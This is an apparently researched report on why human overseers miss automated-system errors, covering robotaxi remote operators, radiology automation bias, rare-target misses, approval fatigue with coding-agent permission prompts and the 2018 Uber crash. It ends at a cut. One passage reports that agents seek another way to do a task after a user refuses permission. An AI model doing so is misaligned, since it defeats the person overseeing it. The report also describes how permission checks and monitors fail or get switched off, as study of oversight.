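Tesla, which has run robotaxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its operators more power. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its own system grants access, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

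Delay matters more in remote driving because the operator reacts to the road through a video feed. Research cited by Senator Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, during which a car going 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres. Tesla did not give the senator its own figures.

Waymo's approach differs from Tesla's only in degree. Its specially trained operators have a tool that lets them prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's option has probably become more important since September 2026, when the company started commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, notes that these cars lack a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals. A police officer therefore can't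 just get into a stranded one and drive it away.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked an operator to confirm that it could go, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution early in its service.

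Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual and operators fell behind. Waymo does not explain the timing, though 5 PM is about sunset there in December. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service.

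Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars by hand in the rest, which fits the city's count of at least 63 retrievals. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that figure evidently counts stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

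SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to testimony by the head of the emergency department, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline.

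Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The evidence mostly supports that reading. The cars could handle dark signals, and the operators could presumably recognise one. The trouble was that a rule made the cars ask for help and wait, and there were too few people to answer them all at once.

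### Why enough operators on average can be too few

A simple queue shows how this happens. The rates are invented, because Waymo does not publish the real ones. Suppose 70 operators each need one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 70 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 50 requests a minute, and the operators are busy about 71% of the time.

Normal requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van in one street and a fallen branch in another, so the number arriving each minute varies only a little. If requests arrive independently at an average of 50 a minute, the standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7. More than 70 will arrive in only about three minutes out of every thousand, and the operators soon catch up.

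A power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help with the same problem at once. If requests jump to 150 a minute and the operators can still answer only 70, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one must wait more than 11 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to 50, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it. The average over the whole day is still below 51 requests a minute, so comparing it with the operators' capacity of 70 would not reveal the problem.

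A real backlog eventually stops growing, because a car that is already waiting doesn't need to send the same question again. If all 829 cars had been waiting at once, operators working at the invented rate could have answered them in about 12 minutes. But stuck cars can also block others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone would. Freeing one car first may release several others, but a first-come, first-served queue doesn't take this into account.

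Growth makes the problem easier to overlook. If a fleet sends four times as many requests, 200 a minute, the standard deviation only doubles, to about 14. The company then needs only about 240 operators, instead of 280, for the same protection against ordinary variation, but this leaves proportionally less spare capacity for a blackout. Waymo expects requests to grow more slowly than the miles its cars drive, and plans to adjust staffing accordingly.

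Each request for help also causes more delay during a surge. The deferral rule weighs an operator's accuracy advantage against a fixed penalty for a review, but when requests queue, each extra question delays every car later in the queue. Waymo's checks at dark signals may have been worthwhile when operators were free but harmful once they were busy.

Waymo has since changed what its cars ask. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there use that information at dark traffic lights. A Waymo director said at a city hearing in March 2026 that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights and a system for deciding which problems its staff should handle first.

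The regional marking removes only one kind of question, and an earthquake or flood would produce others. The alert and the prioritising are more general, but they help only if someone acts on them quickly. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of cars available. Taking cars off the road early shortens the queue whatever the question is. Waymo also took cars off the road, but only 55 minutes after the surge began. At the hearing, its representatives would not say when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

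After the blackout, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that regulators should control how companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A limit on wait times during a surge in requests would be more relevant to that evening than a limit on signal delay, since the cars waited minutes for a reply and the signal took a fraction of a second.

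### The school bus in Austin

In the second well-documented failure, the remote operator answered promptly but incorrectly. At about 7:55 AM on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

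A Waymo car sent a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another driver passed the bus. The operator answered no, and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The board has not yet explained why the operator got it wrong.

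The case bears on an assurance from all seven companies in Markey's inquiry that a car will not follow unsafe advice. That assurance is plausible for some kinds of advice. If an operator proposes a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. An answer to a factual question is harder to check. The car asked about the signals because its own reading of them was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. Its safety check could establish that the lane ahead was clear, which it probably was, but the danger was that a child might step into the lane a moment later.

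A car could guard against operator errors by treating the answer as evidence instead of as an instruction. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a car estimates a 70% chance that a bus is loading, and that operators get such questions wrong 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the bus is loading in 700, and operators wrongly answer "no" in 14 of them. In the other 300, they correctly answer "no" 294 times. So 14 of the 308 "no" answers are wrong, or about 4.5%.

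Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake is. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting behind one that isn't loading, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1%, so a single "no" would not be enough. A second "no" from another operator would cut the chance to about 0.1%, provided the two operators make unrelated mistakes. That is doubtful if both are looking at the same blurred video. Alternatively, the car could stay stopped until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded away, though this would mean some unnecessary waiting.

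One wrong answer is not enough to show how often operators are wrong. Human drivers were careless too, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had a person at the wheel. But operators employed to answer such questions should do better than drivers in a hurry, and only Waymo knows whether they usually do.

### The federal investigations

Remote operators' advice explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. This can happen even when no operator has given the car bad advice.

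Violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when pupils use the buses. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23 and later added a case from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

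On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, later changes may have succeeded where the first update failed, although the lack of citations could also mean that police learned of fewer violations.

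Neither agency has established what share of the incidents involved an operator. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out between early 2027 and early 2028. NHTSA and the NTSB also opened investigations into the Santa Monica collision.

### What the companies told Senator Markey, and what they withheld

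Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote operators. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) sets out the results. All seven companies refused to disclose how often operators step in to help, but they did reveal a good deal about how their arrangements differ.

| Company | What operators can do | Where they work | One-way signal delay |
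|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Also drive the car, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
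| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Markey's office objects particularly to Waymo's use of overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo answers that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to a crash, to operators in the United States. The senator's office also uses the school bus case to ask whether the operator had a US licence, but the case is weak evidence for his side because that operator was in Michigan and the licensing concern is about overseas staff.

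The report's concern about signal delay is also largely untested. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote advice, as opposed to remote driving, becomes dangerous.

The companies' refusal to disclose how often operators help is more serious. Waymo told Markey that the number of requests is not material to judging its system, because its cars resolve a vast majority of them before an operator answers, and that competitors could learn from the details. A raw count could mislead, since one company's cars may ask as a formality and another's only when stuck. But Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would address much of the objection, and the companies withheld it too. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions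 in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but without totals these figures do not show how much help its cars need.

Waymo's other figures set only a loose limit on how often its cars ask for help. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 400 a minute. If each answer took a minute, 70 operators working nonstop could answer at most one request for every 6 miles driven. The true rate could be one request every 6 miles or one every 600. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of operators to cars was confidential, though the same letter gave the approximate number of each.

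Outsiders could better judge a system like this if they also knew how long cars wait at the busiest times and how often operators' answers are wrong. The details of the blackout and the school bus incident are known only because a regulator demanded an account of the first and a camera on the bus recorded the second.

### Handover from a bot to customer service staff

Customer service has the same problem, but with less danger. Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, and in July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted it had not properly assessed whether it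 still needed the jobs.

The two sides disagreed about the number of calls, but even a correct count can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's staff answer 1,000 calls a day averaging four minutes each, for 4,000 minutes of work. A bot takes over the 400 simplest calls, which used to take two minutes each. The staff now answer 40% fewer calls, but their work falls by only 800 minutes, or 20%, because the calls left to them are longer. If the staff had been fully busy before and the bank cut their number by 40%, the remaining staff would have 2,400 minutes a day for 3,200 minutes of work.

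## Why do people who approve or monitor AI miss errors?

The remote operator in Novi who misread the school bus was answering one direct question. Most people who oversee AI have the vaguer task of noticing a rare error in a long run of outputs that are nearly all fine.

People who approve or monitor AI miss errors for four main reasons. Two are automation bias and approval fatigue. The third is that when errors are rare, people come to expect none and want more evidence before they object. The fourth is that, over months or years, people can lose the skill to judge the work, which can leave them unable to recognise an error even when rested and attentive. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it does not restore lost skill.

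### Following a wrong suggestion

Much of the careful evidence on automation bias comes from studies of radiologists, because researchers can check their answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

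| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare images with right and wrong suggestions but don't include radiologists working alone, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. Still, trained radiologists seem very unlikely to rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly without suggestions.

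In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. If the suggestions had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 30%, the inexperienced group would have averaged about 77% correct instead of 62%, assuming each wrong suggestion misled them just as often.

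Experience only reduced the effect in that study, but seemed to remove it in another. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without its marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune.

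Teaching people about AI may not protect them from its errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. About 70% of both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped a little, only that it was not enough.

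People miss some AI errors because they rely on advice when they are unsure, which has little to do with AI itself. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same bad advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

A missing alert can mislead people as well. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently made a similar mistake, taking a withheld prediction to mean "no".

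False alarms did less damage in the same study. With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without it, although they spent slightly less time looking at the images (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Perhaps a mark gives an expert a specific spot to inspect and dismiss, while an unmarked cancer gives no reason to look again. The study can't confirm this because it had only ten readers and its test set deliberately included many AI errors.

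### When almost nothing is wrong

Errors by a good AI system are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, like the contents of an X-rayed bag. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that an image contained no tool.

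Research suggests that when errors are rare, people miss them mainly because they want more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they are bored. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's *sensitivity*, or how well they could tell targets from everything else, hardly changed. Their *criterion*, or how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target, shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

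A calculation shows why someone might do this without being lazy. Suppose that each bag gives a screener an impression of danger that can be written as a number. For harmless bags the numbers follow a bell curve around 0, and for bags with a weapon they follow an equally wide curve around 3, measured in standard deviations. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d,

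where d is the distance between the curves (here 3) and p is the share of bags that contain a weapon. If weapons are in half the bags, the second term is zero and the threshold is 1.5. The screener then misses about 7% of weapons and stops about 7% of harmless bags.

Now suppose that only one bag in 100 contains a weapon. Among 10,000 bags, a screener who keeps the old threshold misses 7 of the 100 weapons and stops 661 harmless bags. By the formula, the best threshold is about 3.03, where the screener misses 51 weapons and stops 12 harmless bags. Total mistakes fall from 668 to 63, but 44 more weapons get through. A screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should make this change, and it is a bad change only because missing a weapon is so much worse than stopping a harmless bag. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold should stay at 1.5.

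Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A programmer who approves an agent's commands gets a crude version of this feedback each time a command runs and nothing visibly breaks. If the laboratory result holds in this setting, each harmless command makes the programmer a little readier to approve the next one.

The average shift is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that studies with unimpressive results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. On the other hand, most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and real errors can be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal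 items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This complicates the criticism of the mammography experiment. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in three out of ten cases have plenty of chances to become suspicious. A system that is wrong once in 200 cases makes far fewer mistakes, but the person checking may miss a larger share of them.

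### Approving one command after another

Coding agents make a great many approval requests, few of which are dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the largest test of how people handle these requests, and explains why the company's coding tool would hand most approvals to an automated check.

An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked permission before it ran commands. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose.

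Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. The drop could also come from the rarity effect, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned to expect more of them. A study could separate the two explanations by giving some testers a break, which should reduce tiredness but leave most of that expectation in place. Anthropic did not report such a comparison. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the company does not explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see it.

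In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone is weak evidence, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The planted command is much better evidence of reflexive approval.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, which is a guess, and users catch 13.6% of those, a user will see about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command they refuse (1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136)). Over those prompts, the user will also approve about six dangerous commands. At a refusal rate of 3%, they will refuse about 220 commands that were not dangerous, though some of those refusals will be useful because the agent was on the wrong track.

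At two seconds per prompt, 7,350 prompts take about four hours. That may be worth the time to save a company's customer database, but not a scratch file. At the 5% rate of late sessions, one refusal takes 20,000 prompts, or about 11 hours.

The 13.6% figure could be too high or too low. With 1,053 testers, chance moves it by only about two points either way, so the setting is a bigger concern. The testers were working on somebody else's practice code and had little to lose. They might look harder at a command that could delete their own project. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a real one may look routine. The figure also depends on how many of the planted prompts came early.

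Anthropic also stood to gain from evidence that people performed poorly, because it sells Claude Code and was arguing for the automated check that replaced the prompts. Still, an outside vendor recorded the answers, and outsiders have found the basic result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that its check stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

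Even an alert user can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files, and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 cases the action went through without review, typically because users had switched on a mode that approves everything and spares them hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

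*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a user refuses permission. It also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people may approve out of fatigue, habit, or pressure to deliver.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often, are written in ordinary language, and concern things the programmer has opinions about. But reading a plan carefully gives little protection if the agent later departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

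### Losing the skill to judge

The three mechanisms above can affect even people who know the job well. Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, describes how people gradually lose that knowledge. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator, now out of practice, has to take over when the machine fails. Failures tend to happen in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual.

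Bainbridge added that the first generation of monitors relies on skills it gained by doing the work by hand, which later generations won't have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest spending on training their monitors.

The best-known modern test comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

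The fall may have happened because doctors had come to rely on the marks. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. Sánchez lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes, because the study compared two periods and did not assign participants to groups. The fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers, according to The Hospitalist. That might mean that skilled doctors have more to lose, but a centre with an unusually good three months will also tend to do worse in the next three by chance alone.

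A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
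|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's gain with AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group differed significantly from where it had started once the AI was removed. They therefore found no measurable loss of skill among the doctors or learning among the beginners.

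The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is close to the fall at the Polish centres. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez describes, AI's benefit was concentrated in small adenomas. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing the smallest adenomas. Also, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

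The Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish centres kept using it for some patients. A doctor who works with the AI's marks in the morning and without them in the afternoon may miss adenomas out of habit, even though their underlying skill is intact. If so, the Polish result is closer to automation bias than to the slow loss of skill Bainbridge described. Neither study lasted long enough to observe a generation of doctors who trained with the AI from the start, the group Bainbridge worried about most.

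### Does overseeing AI wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable oversight takes critical judgement, knowledge of the work, and an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. People keep these capacities by using them, but an agent takes over the work that exercised them and produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anybody can read. The errors left to catch are rare and difficult. If developers then train the next model on the overseer's careless approvals, the problem can reinforce itself.

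One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. On this view, current findings describe a transition, and designing around them would entrench a problem that is about to go away.

They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent proposes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan with many steps as it runs. They add that reports of lost concentration and declining skill are increasing, and that an EEG study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also argue that people may not have time to adapt, because agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects.

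The first point is the strongest. Knowing that a search engine is often wrong about medicine stays useful for years, but knowing that last month's agent was careless with files is little help in judging this month's. The evidence that people's skills decline is thinner. The self-reports come from people who chose to write about the problem, and brain connectivity during essay writing is a very indirect measure of the ability to spot a bad command. The Norwegian trial, which measured performance after the AI was removed, found no decline, though its endoscopists had used a narrow tool and were not supervising an agent.

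The word "degrades" can also mean either a temporary decline or a permanent loss of judgement. The testers who refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session might have been back at 17% the next morning, which would be a scheduling problem. Permanent loss would be much worse, and showing it would require following the same overseers for a year or more and testing them when rested.

Many users are adapting to permission prompts by avoiding them. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. This may be a reasonable way for programmers to save time, given how few errors the prompts catch. But these users have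 stopped overseeing the agent command by command rather than learned to do it well.

### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and the system and taking over if the car made a mistake.

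The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it lost the history of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when the computer was driving.

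Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named this inattention the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Some months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage.

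The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a *moral crumple zone*. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of these accidents focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had confused them.

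The idea fits Vasquez only partly. Once the car was 1.2 seconds from Herzberg, nobody could reasonably have expected a person to prevent the crash. In the seconds before that, Vasquez did have control, but was looking at a phone. However, Uber had put one person alone in a car that mostly drove itself, to wait for something rare, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier, citing wartime research on radar operators, that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Inattention in such a job is therefore a foreseeable design fault as well as a personal failing.

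Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

Approval prompts could put a programmer in a similar position. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log will record who approved the command, but it will be easy to overlook the thousands of harmless requests that person had already answered.

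## When do users accept, edit or reject what an AI suggests?

Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command accepted the machine's proposal too readily. People also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that would have helped them. Psychologists studied both mistakes long before coding agents existed, and their two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Losing faith after a mistake

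Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read a past student's application data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's percentile among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. A statistical model made the same forecast from the same data. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten rounds, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

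*Algorithm aversion* is the reluctance to use a superior algorithm after learning that it is imperfect. In one study, participants chose whether to bet on a model or a human. Before choosing, some saw the model's results on 15 practice cases, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. The model beat the participants in this study and in four similar ones, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results. The model did better than the human for 83% of them, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

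People judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

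Some of this reaction was reasonable. In the practice round of the first study, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and participants by about 27. Always answering "50th percentile" would have been off by about 25, if the students were spread evenly. Participants were right to think that the model was poor, but they made a mistake by betting on a worse forecaster. The model was clearly good at another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, where it was off by about 4 places and people by about 8. Seeing the model perform put fewer people off in that task, though the participants also came from a different pool.

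### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. That figure was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment and was one pound from the truth. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people.

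They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

If someone first guesses 183 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 174, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was the average when people believed the advice came from an algorithm. When they believed it came from other people, the average was 0.30, which would have moved the same person only to 177.

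| Task | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Guess a man's weight (repeated with students) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one person will like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the last task, which is about romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected participants to favour the human advice.

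### How both results can hold

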